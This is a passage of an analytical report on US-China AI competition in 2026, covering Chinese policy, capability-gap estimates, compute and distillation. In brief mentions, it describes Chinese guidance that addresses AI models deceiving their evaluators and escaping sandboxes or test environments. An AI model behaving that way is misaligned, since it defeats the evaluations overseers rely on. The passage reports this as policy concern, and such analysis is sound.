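Xi had set out the government's general position before this dispute began, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised his remarks in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Xi asked countries to keep AI development open, to watch for risks so that AI stays "secure and controllable", to include different civilisations, and to work together to improve global governance. He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training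 programmes over five years. The day before, his foreign minister had signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, discussed Xi's speech in *Kimi and Xi*. Its host, Jordan Schneider, thought perhaps the most interesting passage was the one on risk, in which Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Schneider's colleague Irene Zhang cautioned that a speech of this kind sets an ideological direction and does not give regulators specific instructions.

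Aqib Zakaria, another member of the staff, suggested that Chinese leaders see AI as a normal technology, much like the internet. In this view, a country should spread AI as widely as it can and protect itself with good cybersecurity, so openness and safety don't conflict. If Xi believes this, his estimate of *p*, the probability in the earlier tables that a project goes out of control, would be too low for him to prefer restraint to racing, even if he trusted the Americans completely. Schneider thought the Chinese government could change its mind quickly if an AI system frightened it.

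This reading supports Johnson's premise more than Guo's complaint about fearmongering does. Washington would address the complaint by being more polite or making a fairer offer, but neither would persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real.

### Slowing down as containment

The harshest Chinese attacks came from the press. On 13 September an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Two days later the paper added that he was acting out of commercial self-interest, to protect a technological monopoly, according to *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

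Global Times developed the argument in the article that Sputnik reprinted. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the paper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not bought them an overwhelming lead. Both men are commentators, and their views are not government policy, though a state newspaper chose to print them. Guo's reported answers don't go as far as their comments.

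Calls to slow down or coordinate on AI safety have come alongside US accusations against Chinese developers and tighter chip controls. Amodei's essay calling for pacing also asks Washington to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop smuggling, cut off Chinese firms' remote use of data centres abroad, and crack down on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. He acknowledges that these measures could widen the American lead. A few days before he published the essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. In April the White House had alleged theft from American laboratories "on an industrial scale". Guo rejected the allegation, saying there was no evidence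 for it (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). On 16 November, three days before Xi asked Trump for coordination on AI safety, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips.

The commentators describe this package accurately, but their claims about motives are less convincing. The Global Times article treats both the American call to slow down and the American refusal of a moratorium as attempts to contain China. Because it explains opposite policies the same way, it cannot show that slowing down in particular is a trick. Trump says that restraint would please China, which is hard to reconcile with how Beijing received Amodei's essay. He and the newspaper are each reacting to half of Amodei's proposal, which would reduce the American lead through pacing and slow China through chip controls.

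Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued in Lianhe Zaobao that the measures Amodei wants can have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but that they easily become competition policy if people judge them by whether they delay Chinese progress. Amodei would reply that the delay serves safety, because a longer lead leaves more room to slow down. That reply is consistent, but the measures that would let the United States slow down alone also give Chinese readers the most reason to think the slowdown is aimed at them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a one-sided limit first and Chinese cooperation later.

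### What China already requires

Trump's statement that China has no guardrails is wrong about AI in general, though it is closer to the truth about the frontier.

As Zhao explains, China's main rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Before launch, they may have to file with the authorities and pass a security assessment. After launch, they must police content, protect users and label AI-generated content. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services also set duties for handling and annotating training data, and let regulators inspect the data and the algorithms.

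These rules are binding and can hold back a release, but they were not designed for runaway systems. MacCarthy describes the Chinese review as a tool for controlling AI-generated content and says officials could easily adapt it to safety. The rules may not cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally, because it offers nothing to the public. According to Zhao, releasing an open-weight model may not clearly count as providing a service either. This is a large gap because Chinese developers release so many open-weight models.

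The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is the Chinese document closest to Amodei's concerns. TC260, a national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, released it on 14 September, the same day that Guo complained of fearmongering. The framework covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, as well as models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments. It also asks developers to check safety during training. Chinese experts working for the state thus share much of the American worry, but the framework is guidance and gives no outside evaluator a legal right to continuing access while a company trains a model. Amodei wants governments to require such access.

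On 1 September China's internet regulator called for vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. The standards committee TC260 published a guide to deploying AI agents safely in July and opened a consultation on a guide to developing them on 18 September, though neither guide is a mandatory standard.

How much guidance achieves depends on the companies. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk got the impression from talking to Chinese AI researchers that they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, because computing power is scarce and they don't want to use it for more than that. If so, Framework 3.0 will change little until someone makes it binding, but a binding version could change a lot. Her colleagues disagree about what regulators check today. Zakaria doubts that they test for hacking or biological capabilities.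 Zhang agrees that no such tests exist on paper but suspects that officials stay in close contact with the laboratories and know roughly what is coming.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government gives outsiders the right to watch a frontier model during training. Zhao notes that embedded evaluators are a proposal in the United States, not a regulation.

### Whether the strongest Chinese models will stay open

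On 14 July MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He thinks Chinese leaders fear that the United States could use such models to attack their networks, just as American officials fear that China could attack theirs. He cites no document or official for the claim.

In a speech in Shanghai three days later, Xi praised open source. Schneider advised listeners not to take the speech at face value. He compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which Xi promised an open China shortly before China began a campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. Zakaria thought Xi was warning companies that want to close their models.

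The ChinaTalk staff sketched three ways China might handle a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Officials might let the company publish the weights as usual, or they might have the model tested before release. Or the state might take the model for its own use and let the company release only a weakened version. Three of the staff gave this last scenario a 15 per cent chance. Zakaria objects that officials would first have to know the model was exceptional, and he doubts they have a system for finding out.

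Events so far favour the first scenario. JPMorgan analysts quoted in the Global Times article list Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, among the summer's open-weight releases and describe them as free to download. But these releases are an imperfect test of MacCarthy's claim. Schneider judged that K3 was still less capable than Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, and a Chinese rule covering only the most capable models might have allowed K3's release anyway.

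If Beijing did close its strongest models, it would be limiting their release for its own reasons, without a treaty or an American concession. An American rule requiring tests before release would then be much less one-sided than Johnson assumes.

### What Washington has proposed to Beijing

No American official in these statements offers China a mutual limit on frontier AI. Amodei made his proposal as the head of a company. Altman, who supported him, wrote that the companies would need their government's help "for international coordination". So far the government has declined to seek a slowdown.

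According to Townhall, the Trump administration persuaded every G20 member, including China, to accept the nonbinding Carolina Principles in August 2026. The principles urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to limit new rules to harms that are both novel and demonstrated. Townhall is a partisan outlet that approves of the principles. If its account is right, the administration's main multilateral request to China on AI rules that summer was for lighter regulation. China also agreed to a dialogue and to a channel for reporting serious incidents.

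Beijing has rejected a one-sided call from an executive who also wanted to restrict its chips, and it has accepted the American government's modest proposals, so no one has tested the premise that China will not restrain itself. Chinese leaders might well refuse a serious offer. They may think the danger is small, and they would certainly raise the question that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks about what cooperation on frontier safety looks like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Sun thinks the two countries could still make progress by starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither wants.

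American officials give China as their reason for not slowing down, as Trump did on 13 September, on 14 September and again in November. Chinese officials give American conduct as a reason to distrust the proposal, but in these statements none of them says that China would slow down if the United States did. Ma comes closest when he predicts that no company will really stop, but he speaks only for himself. Officials don't always state their motives, so these statements are limited evidence of what the motives are. Still, if Chinese leaders race mainly because they want the benefits and doubt the danger, American restraint would do little to change their minds, and evidence about the danger might do more.

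Trump has called the danger a hoax and said he wants to stay ahead because whoever wins AI wins. A Chinese official who heard this would find it hard to put the chance of American restraint above 60 per cent, the threshold for cooperating in the earlier stag hunt.

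## How far Chinese models trail American ones

In July 2026 Axios said that the American lead was gone. In November Trump said that China was a year behind. Both claims are about the capability gap, the American lead in months (*G* in the earlier equation). Most measurements from 2026 fall between the two claims, at roughly four to eight months. The measurements differ partly because Chinese models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others, and partly because there are several ways to convert a test score into months.

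### Turning scores into months

Researchers estimate the gap in months by testing many models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They combine each model's results into one score, then look up when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The gap is the time between the two models' releases.

Combining the results is difficult because not every model has taken every benchmark, and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The usual solution is item response theory, which comes from the marking of examinations and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In its simplest form, a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

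*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Researchers find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a model doesn't get a lower rating just because its tests were harder than those given to other models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These figures appear to cover models up to the end of 2025.

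For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score on 16 April, so DeepSeek was seven and a half months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had scored slightly higher in September, about five months after o3, and neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking beat it that autumn. The gap grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, so it is much smaller just after such a release than just before.

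The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, and frontier models take about five months to gain six points. One model's score is therefore too imprecise to establish whether China is six or seven months behind.

All these figures measure how long ago American developers were at the level Chinese developers have reached now. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both countries advance at the same pace, and the forward-looking gap is longer if China is slower. The forward-looking gap matters more for an American halt, because American models would stay at the same level while Chinese developers worked to reach it. But it requires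 a forecast, so most people quote the backward-looking figure.

A lead in points is also hard to convert into months, because scores at the frontier rise in jumps. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At the usual pace, gaining 8 points would take six or seven months. Both figures can be right. If an American company passed the best open-weight score four months ago and has since released a much stronger model, it is further ahead in points than four months of steady progress would put it.

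### The US government's tests

On 1 May 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

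CAISI used the simple formula above and gave equal weight to five fields. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The results for single benchmarks vary a great deal:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
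|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

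Every model scores close to full marks in science and mathematics, so these tests can no longer show much of a gap. The differences are far larger in hacking, abstract puzzles and PortBench. CAISI had found a similar pattern when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model scored 89.3 on a general knowledge test, against 89.8 for GPT-5, but only 40 on a set of hacking tasks, against 73.5.

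Critics object that outsiders cannot repeat tests that CAISI keeps private. According to a Russian article, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), two of the nine benchmarks are closed and the gap is largest on those two. It gives CTF-Archive-Diamond as an example, but CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, and DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by the most on that benchmark, 39 percentage points. The two closed benchmarks are PortBench, where the gap is 34 points, and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where it is 33. The puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, so PortBench is the only test that CAISI both wrote and keeps private.

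One commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, offered two readings of the PortBench result. One is that DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, in which case a private test measures its ability more accurately. The other is that an American agency may be reporting that American models win on tests only it can run. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because of those results. Keeping a test private stops developers from training models on its questions, but it also means nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for mistakes.

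The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It also objects that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening over time, while the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The eight-month estimate is close to Epoch's average, so the claim that the gap is widening is more doubtful than the estimate itself.

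CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), did not support that claim. CAISI judged that this open-weight model, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of only four months. But the overall gap may have fallen from eight months to six partly because CAISI changed its method. The new assessment lists no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly.

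Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Bias by CAISI is an unlikely explanation, since it also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead was gone

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it led the ranking for front-end coding (building web pages) on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest American models on general sale. Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise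 Institute, who wrote that the gap, commonly put at six to eight months, had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks."

On 17 July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks, and the top three models were within three points of each other (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

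Axios added that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger systems on the way. The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. The benchmarks also included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, Epoch's early results put Kimi K3 behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

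scaling01 then measured the gap twice. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary Epoch score of 155.5, which scaling01 worked out from the results then available, it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which suit Kimi K3, and scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. "A matter of weeks" was therefore a fair reading of one index, but the Epoch score is the better guide to how general-purpose models compare.

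scaling01 also attempted the forward-looking estimate. If Chinese developers kept to their trend, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, around March 2027. The whole gap would then be 11 months, and almost eight of those months were still to come when Kimi K3 appeared. If they had kept to that trend during an American halt starting in July 2026, the lead would have lasted about eight months, instead of the five that the backward-looking figure suggests.

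A week after Kimi K3's launch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the first official results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment covers only hacking and does not give a gap in months. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network by completing 32 steps in order. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

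In another test, the institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to write working attacks. The most serious attacks let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 wrote no attacks of this kind, while the best American models wrote them for an average of 20 flaws. But Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which came out only a month earlier, on both tests.

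These results are preliminary, as the institutes say. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from the set of 41 flaws alone, because Moonshot's hosting setup prevented them from running all their usual tests. Even so, the difference between zero and 20 is large and hard to reconcile with a lag of a few weeks.

According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. NDTV presents this as a finding about AI in general, but UK AISI was testing cyber tasks. The result still suggests that Chinese developers were gaining ground in 2026, even in a field where they are comparatively weak.

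Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies had released several stronger models in the meantime.

### Autumn 2026

Z.ai said that its next model, GLM-5.3, released in August, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Epoch applied its usual method to a range of hacking benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A developer can choose the benchmark on which its model does best, which is a good reason to prefer a combined score.

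Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, describes an Epoch finding of a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The source is probably Barry's analysis, which is about hacking. The estimate is close to Epoch's long-run average for general capability, so any mislabelling makes little difference to the number, but the article does not independently confirm that average.

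The same article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. In August, the leader had 63 and the best Chinese models had 60, according to *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60* on Techmeme. The gap seems to have grown from three points to 18 in about three months.

Part of that change is due to the index itself. Artificial Analysis replaced some of its benchmarks during the autumn, and Chinese models did worse on the new ones. GLM-5.2 scored 53 in August and 39 under a later version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Opus 5 fell from 63 to 51, so its lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 10 points to 12 even though neither model had changed. American models probably did pull ahead in the autumn, since Fable 5.2 is new and much stronger, but the two lists cannot show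 by how much.

In Arena's general rankings for 16 to 22 November, the best Chinese model was only 39 points behind the leader, but 21 models ranked above it. ITHome (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and that Kimi K3, still the best Chinese model, had 1,488. Chinese models did better at building web pages, where Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth. Kimi K3, which had led that list in July, had fallen to 22nd.

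Arena's general list is a poor way to measure a gap in months. Fable 5.2, which was new that week, had the same 1,503 points as Opus 4.6 from February. Voters choose the answer they like better, and on ordinary questions many of them evidently do not notice nine months of progress. On Arena's list for agents, which uses longer tasks, Fable 5.2 was far ahead of every other model and Qwen4-Max came 18th.

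Several people expect the gap to grow. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could reach nine months if American restrictions on chips and distillation slow Chinese developers further. The nine-month figure is a guess without a published calculation.

At the low end, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University has put the gap at two to three months, about one generation of models. A report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, gives a range of three to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). Trump's figure of one year is at the top of that range and above every average that Epoch, CAISI or UK AISI gave for 2026. A reasonable value of *G* in the equation is six or seven months, with an uncertainty of at least two months either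 way.

### How three per cent and seven months can both be true

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Suppose the best American model scores 165 on Epoch's index and the best Chinese model is seven months behind. At 14 to 15 points a year, seven months of progress is 8 to 9 points, or about 5 per cent of the American model's score.

The percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch could have chosen numbers other than 130 and 150 for its two reference models without changing how they compare. The next table shifts every score up or down by the same amount.

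| Change to every score | American model | Chinese model | Gap in per cent | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 156.5 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Subtract 100 | 65 | 56.5 | 13.1 | 7 |
| Add 1,000 | 1,165 | 1,156.5 | 0.7 | 7 |

Percentage differences in temperature also depend on the scale. A day at 21 degrees Celsius is 5 per cent warmer than one at 20 if measured in Celsius, but less than 3 per cent warmer in Fahrenheit.

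China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. The article does not say which score this percentage is based on. On Arena's general list in November, Kimi K3 ranked 22nd even though the leader's score was only 2.6 per cent higher, at 1,527 points to 1,488. Arena uses a rating system like the one for chess players, so a 39-point difference means that voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. That preference is modest, but it does not show that Chinese models have caught up.

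China Daily also cites a gap of about 3 per cent, which it calls the lowest on record, from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The firm found that the gap had been 15 per cent earlier in 2026 and 9 per cent in May. The 3 per cent figure seems to be based on the scores in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, which reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 81.1 on a benchmark called LiveBench and an Anthropic model got 83.4. LiveBench scores run from a real zero to a ceiling of 100, and near the ceiling the marks each model missed are more informative. DeepSeek missed 18.9 and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek missed 14 per cent more.

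To express the gap as a length of time, someone would need to find out when an American model first scored 81.1 on the same version of LiveBench. If that was in the spring, the 3 per cent gap is also a gap of several months. The fall from 15 per cent to 3 suggests that Chinese models improved quickly on this benchmark, but only three of its 15 ranked models were Chinese.

A small percentage gap between American and Chinese models can help someone judge whether a Chinese model is good enough for office work, but estimating how long America could slow down before losing its lead requires knowing the gap in months.

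### What public scores leave out

Benchmarks can only compare models that evaluators can test. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the American companies very likely have much better models in-house than any they sell. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Researchers who count from release dates leave out this time, so the real gap between laboratories is probably longer than the published one.

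Developers can also train a model on tasks very similar to those in a popular benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. All developers have reason to do this. Chinese developers may gain more from it, since DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both did worse on CAISI's private test than their makers' own results would suggest. But two models and one private test are limited evidence, and the Interconnects author thinks the faster release schedule matters more.

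Scores also depend on how much computing a model may use during a test. CAISI limited each attempt on PortBench to the equivalent of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and each attempt on SWE-Bench Verified to half that. It says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because token limits, instructions and tools differ. The wording of a question can matter as well. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the instructions that Z.ai recommends, scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent, more than the gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reported.

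Models given the same number of tokens can cost different amounts to run. On the Artificial Analysis tests, Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task and Fable 5 cost $2.75, so a user could try Kimi K3 almost three times for the price of one attempt with Fable 5. That narrows the practical gap on tasks where it is easy to check which attempt worked. Kimi K3's price advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.06 per task, is slight. A government that did not care about cost could give its best model a far larger budget than any public benchmark allows, and the country with more computing power would gain most from that.

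CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off to measure their full hacking ability, but the versions on general sale have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the Chinese model may therefore trail the American ones by less than it does in the scores, or even be more useful.

Because the gap is measured by release dates, it can mislead anyone using it to judge the effect of a safety limit. If a law made American companies hold every finished model for three extra months, the published gap would shrink by three months, even if their laboratories were as far ahead as before. To find out whether the limit had reduced America's actual lead, officials would need to know what the companies had built but not released.

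## Why Chinese models stay close with far less computing power

The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the leading Chinese ones, yet Chinese models trail by only six or seven months. Compute is the main thing developers buy to improve their models, so America's lead ought to be longer. Chinese engineers use compute efficiently, but their companies also learn from American models and use American chips. The more they depend on these, the less we should expect China to keep its pace if America slowed down.

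The ratio depends on what people count. The figure of 16, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares the top laboratories in each country and includes the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, compares whole countries and puts the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at roughly three quarters and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of about five. The difference is greatest in manufacturing, where the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity focused on AI risk.

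### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP's researchers looked at how capabilities had risen with compute in the past and estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should, by itself, produce a lead of about 13 months. They then estimated that Chinese companies recover about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. 80,000 Hours describes the benefit as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

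These numbers fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time to the lead, each one adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. With four times as many chips, Chinese laboratories would face a ratio of four instead of 16, which is two doublings:

lead = 3.25 × log₂(16 ÷ 4) = 6.5 months.

The rule also shows why a huge advantage in chips gives a fairly modest lead. If the United States doubled its compute while China's stayed the same, its lead would grow by only about three months.

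The evidence for the distillation half of the estimate is thin. ChinaTalk calls it scarce and gives DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model as an example. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* probably describes one of these experiments. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. That is a large gain, but DeepSeek was teaching a weak model with its own much stronger one. A company that copies a rival's model to improve its best model has less to gain, and the rival may hide much of what the company wants to copy. Getting from this test score to 6.5 months takes a good deal of guesswork.

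A calculation based only on compute also assumes that Chinese laboratories are as good as American ones at turning compute into capability. Some of that skill comes from American research, so the 13 months already include part of what China gains from American work. If Chinese developers had to discover every method themselves, they would be more than 13 months behind.

The ChinaTalk author believes Chinese laboratories gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from American progress, and adds about two months to the published gap because American companies keep finished models in-house for longer. These adjustments are hard to combine. If Chinese laboratories are really nine months behind and distillation saves them 6.5 months, they would be more than 15 months behind without it, but their shortage of computing power explains only 13 of those months. Either something else also holds them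 back, or distillation saves them closer to four months.

### What a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk calls all these benefits "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind someone else. Distillation is the best-documented form. Companies often use it legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A follower can use it to train on another model's finished answers and skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and developers strengthen whatever worked. American firms now spend more than half their computing resources on techniques like reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

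Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding. In September Anthropic reported that more than 180 million messages had gone to five Chinese firms in five months, including 151 million to Alibaba. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

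Anthropic counted how much these companies collected, which doesn't show how much their models improved. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with these companies and has asked policymakers to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on compute. But other companies have complained too. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) also cites documents on distillation from OpenAI and Google.

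Companies that are behind can learn a lot without using a rival's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when people gossip, change jobs or work out a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories built similar models. Knowing that something is possible also makes it a safer investment. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports a source's view that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared. American companies can't do much to prevent this, because they can't sell a product while hiding that it exists.

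ChinaTalk also suggests that followers save money on training materials. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments (sets of automatically marked practice tasks). Suppliers often sell the same materials to others months later for much less. This is plausible, but ChinaTalk gives no actual prices, only a hypothetical example in which the price falls to a tenth.

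Theft could help far more than any of this, since a spy who copied a model's parameters would have the whole model. ChinaTalk counts the theft of parameters and other secrets as a form of drafting. IFP's 6.5-month figure covers only distillation, so any benefit from stolen secrets would add to it.

### American chips in Chinese hands

By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies get some of these chips legally. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, though Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that year. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just below the limits in US export controls on advanced chips.

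Some chips reach China illegally. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can reduce the flow. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

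Chinese companies' biggest channel for getting advanced computing power is renting it abroad. Until November 2026, US rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but didn't stop them from using those chips in data centres abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase, because sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a trained model.

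The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken from American laboratories, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's design.

### Why distillation may explain less

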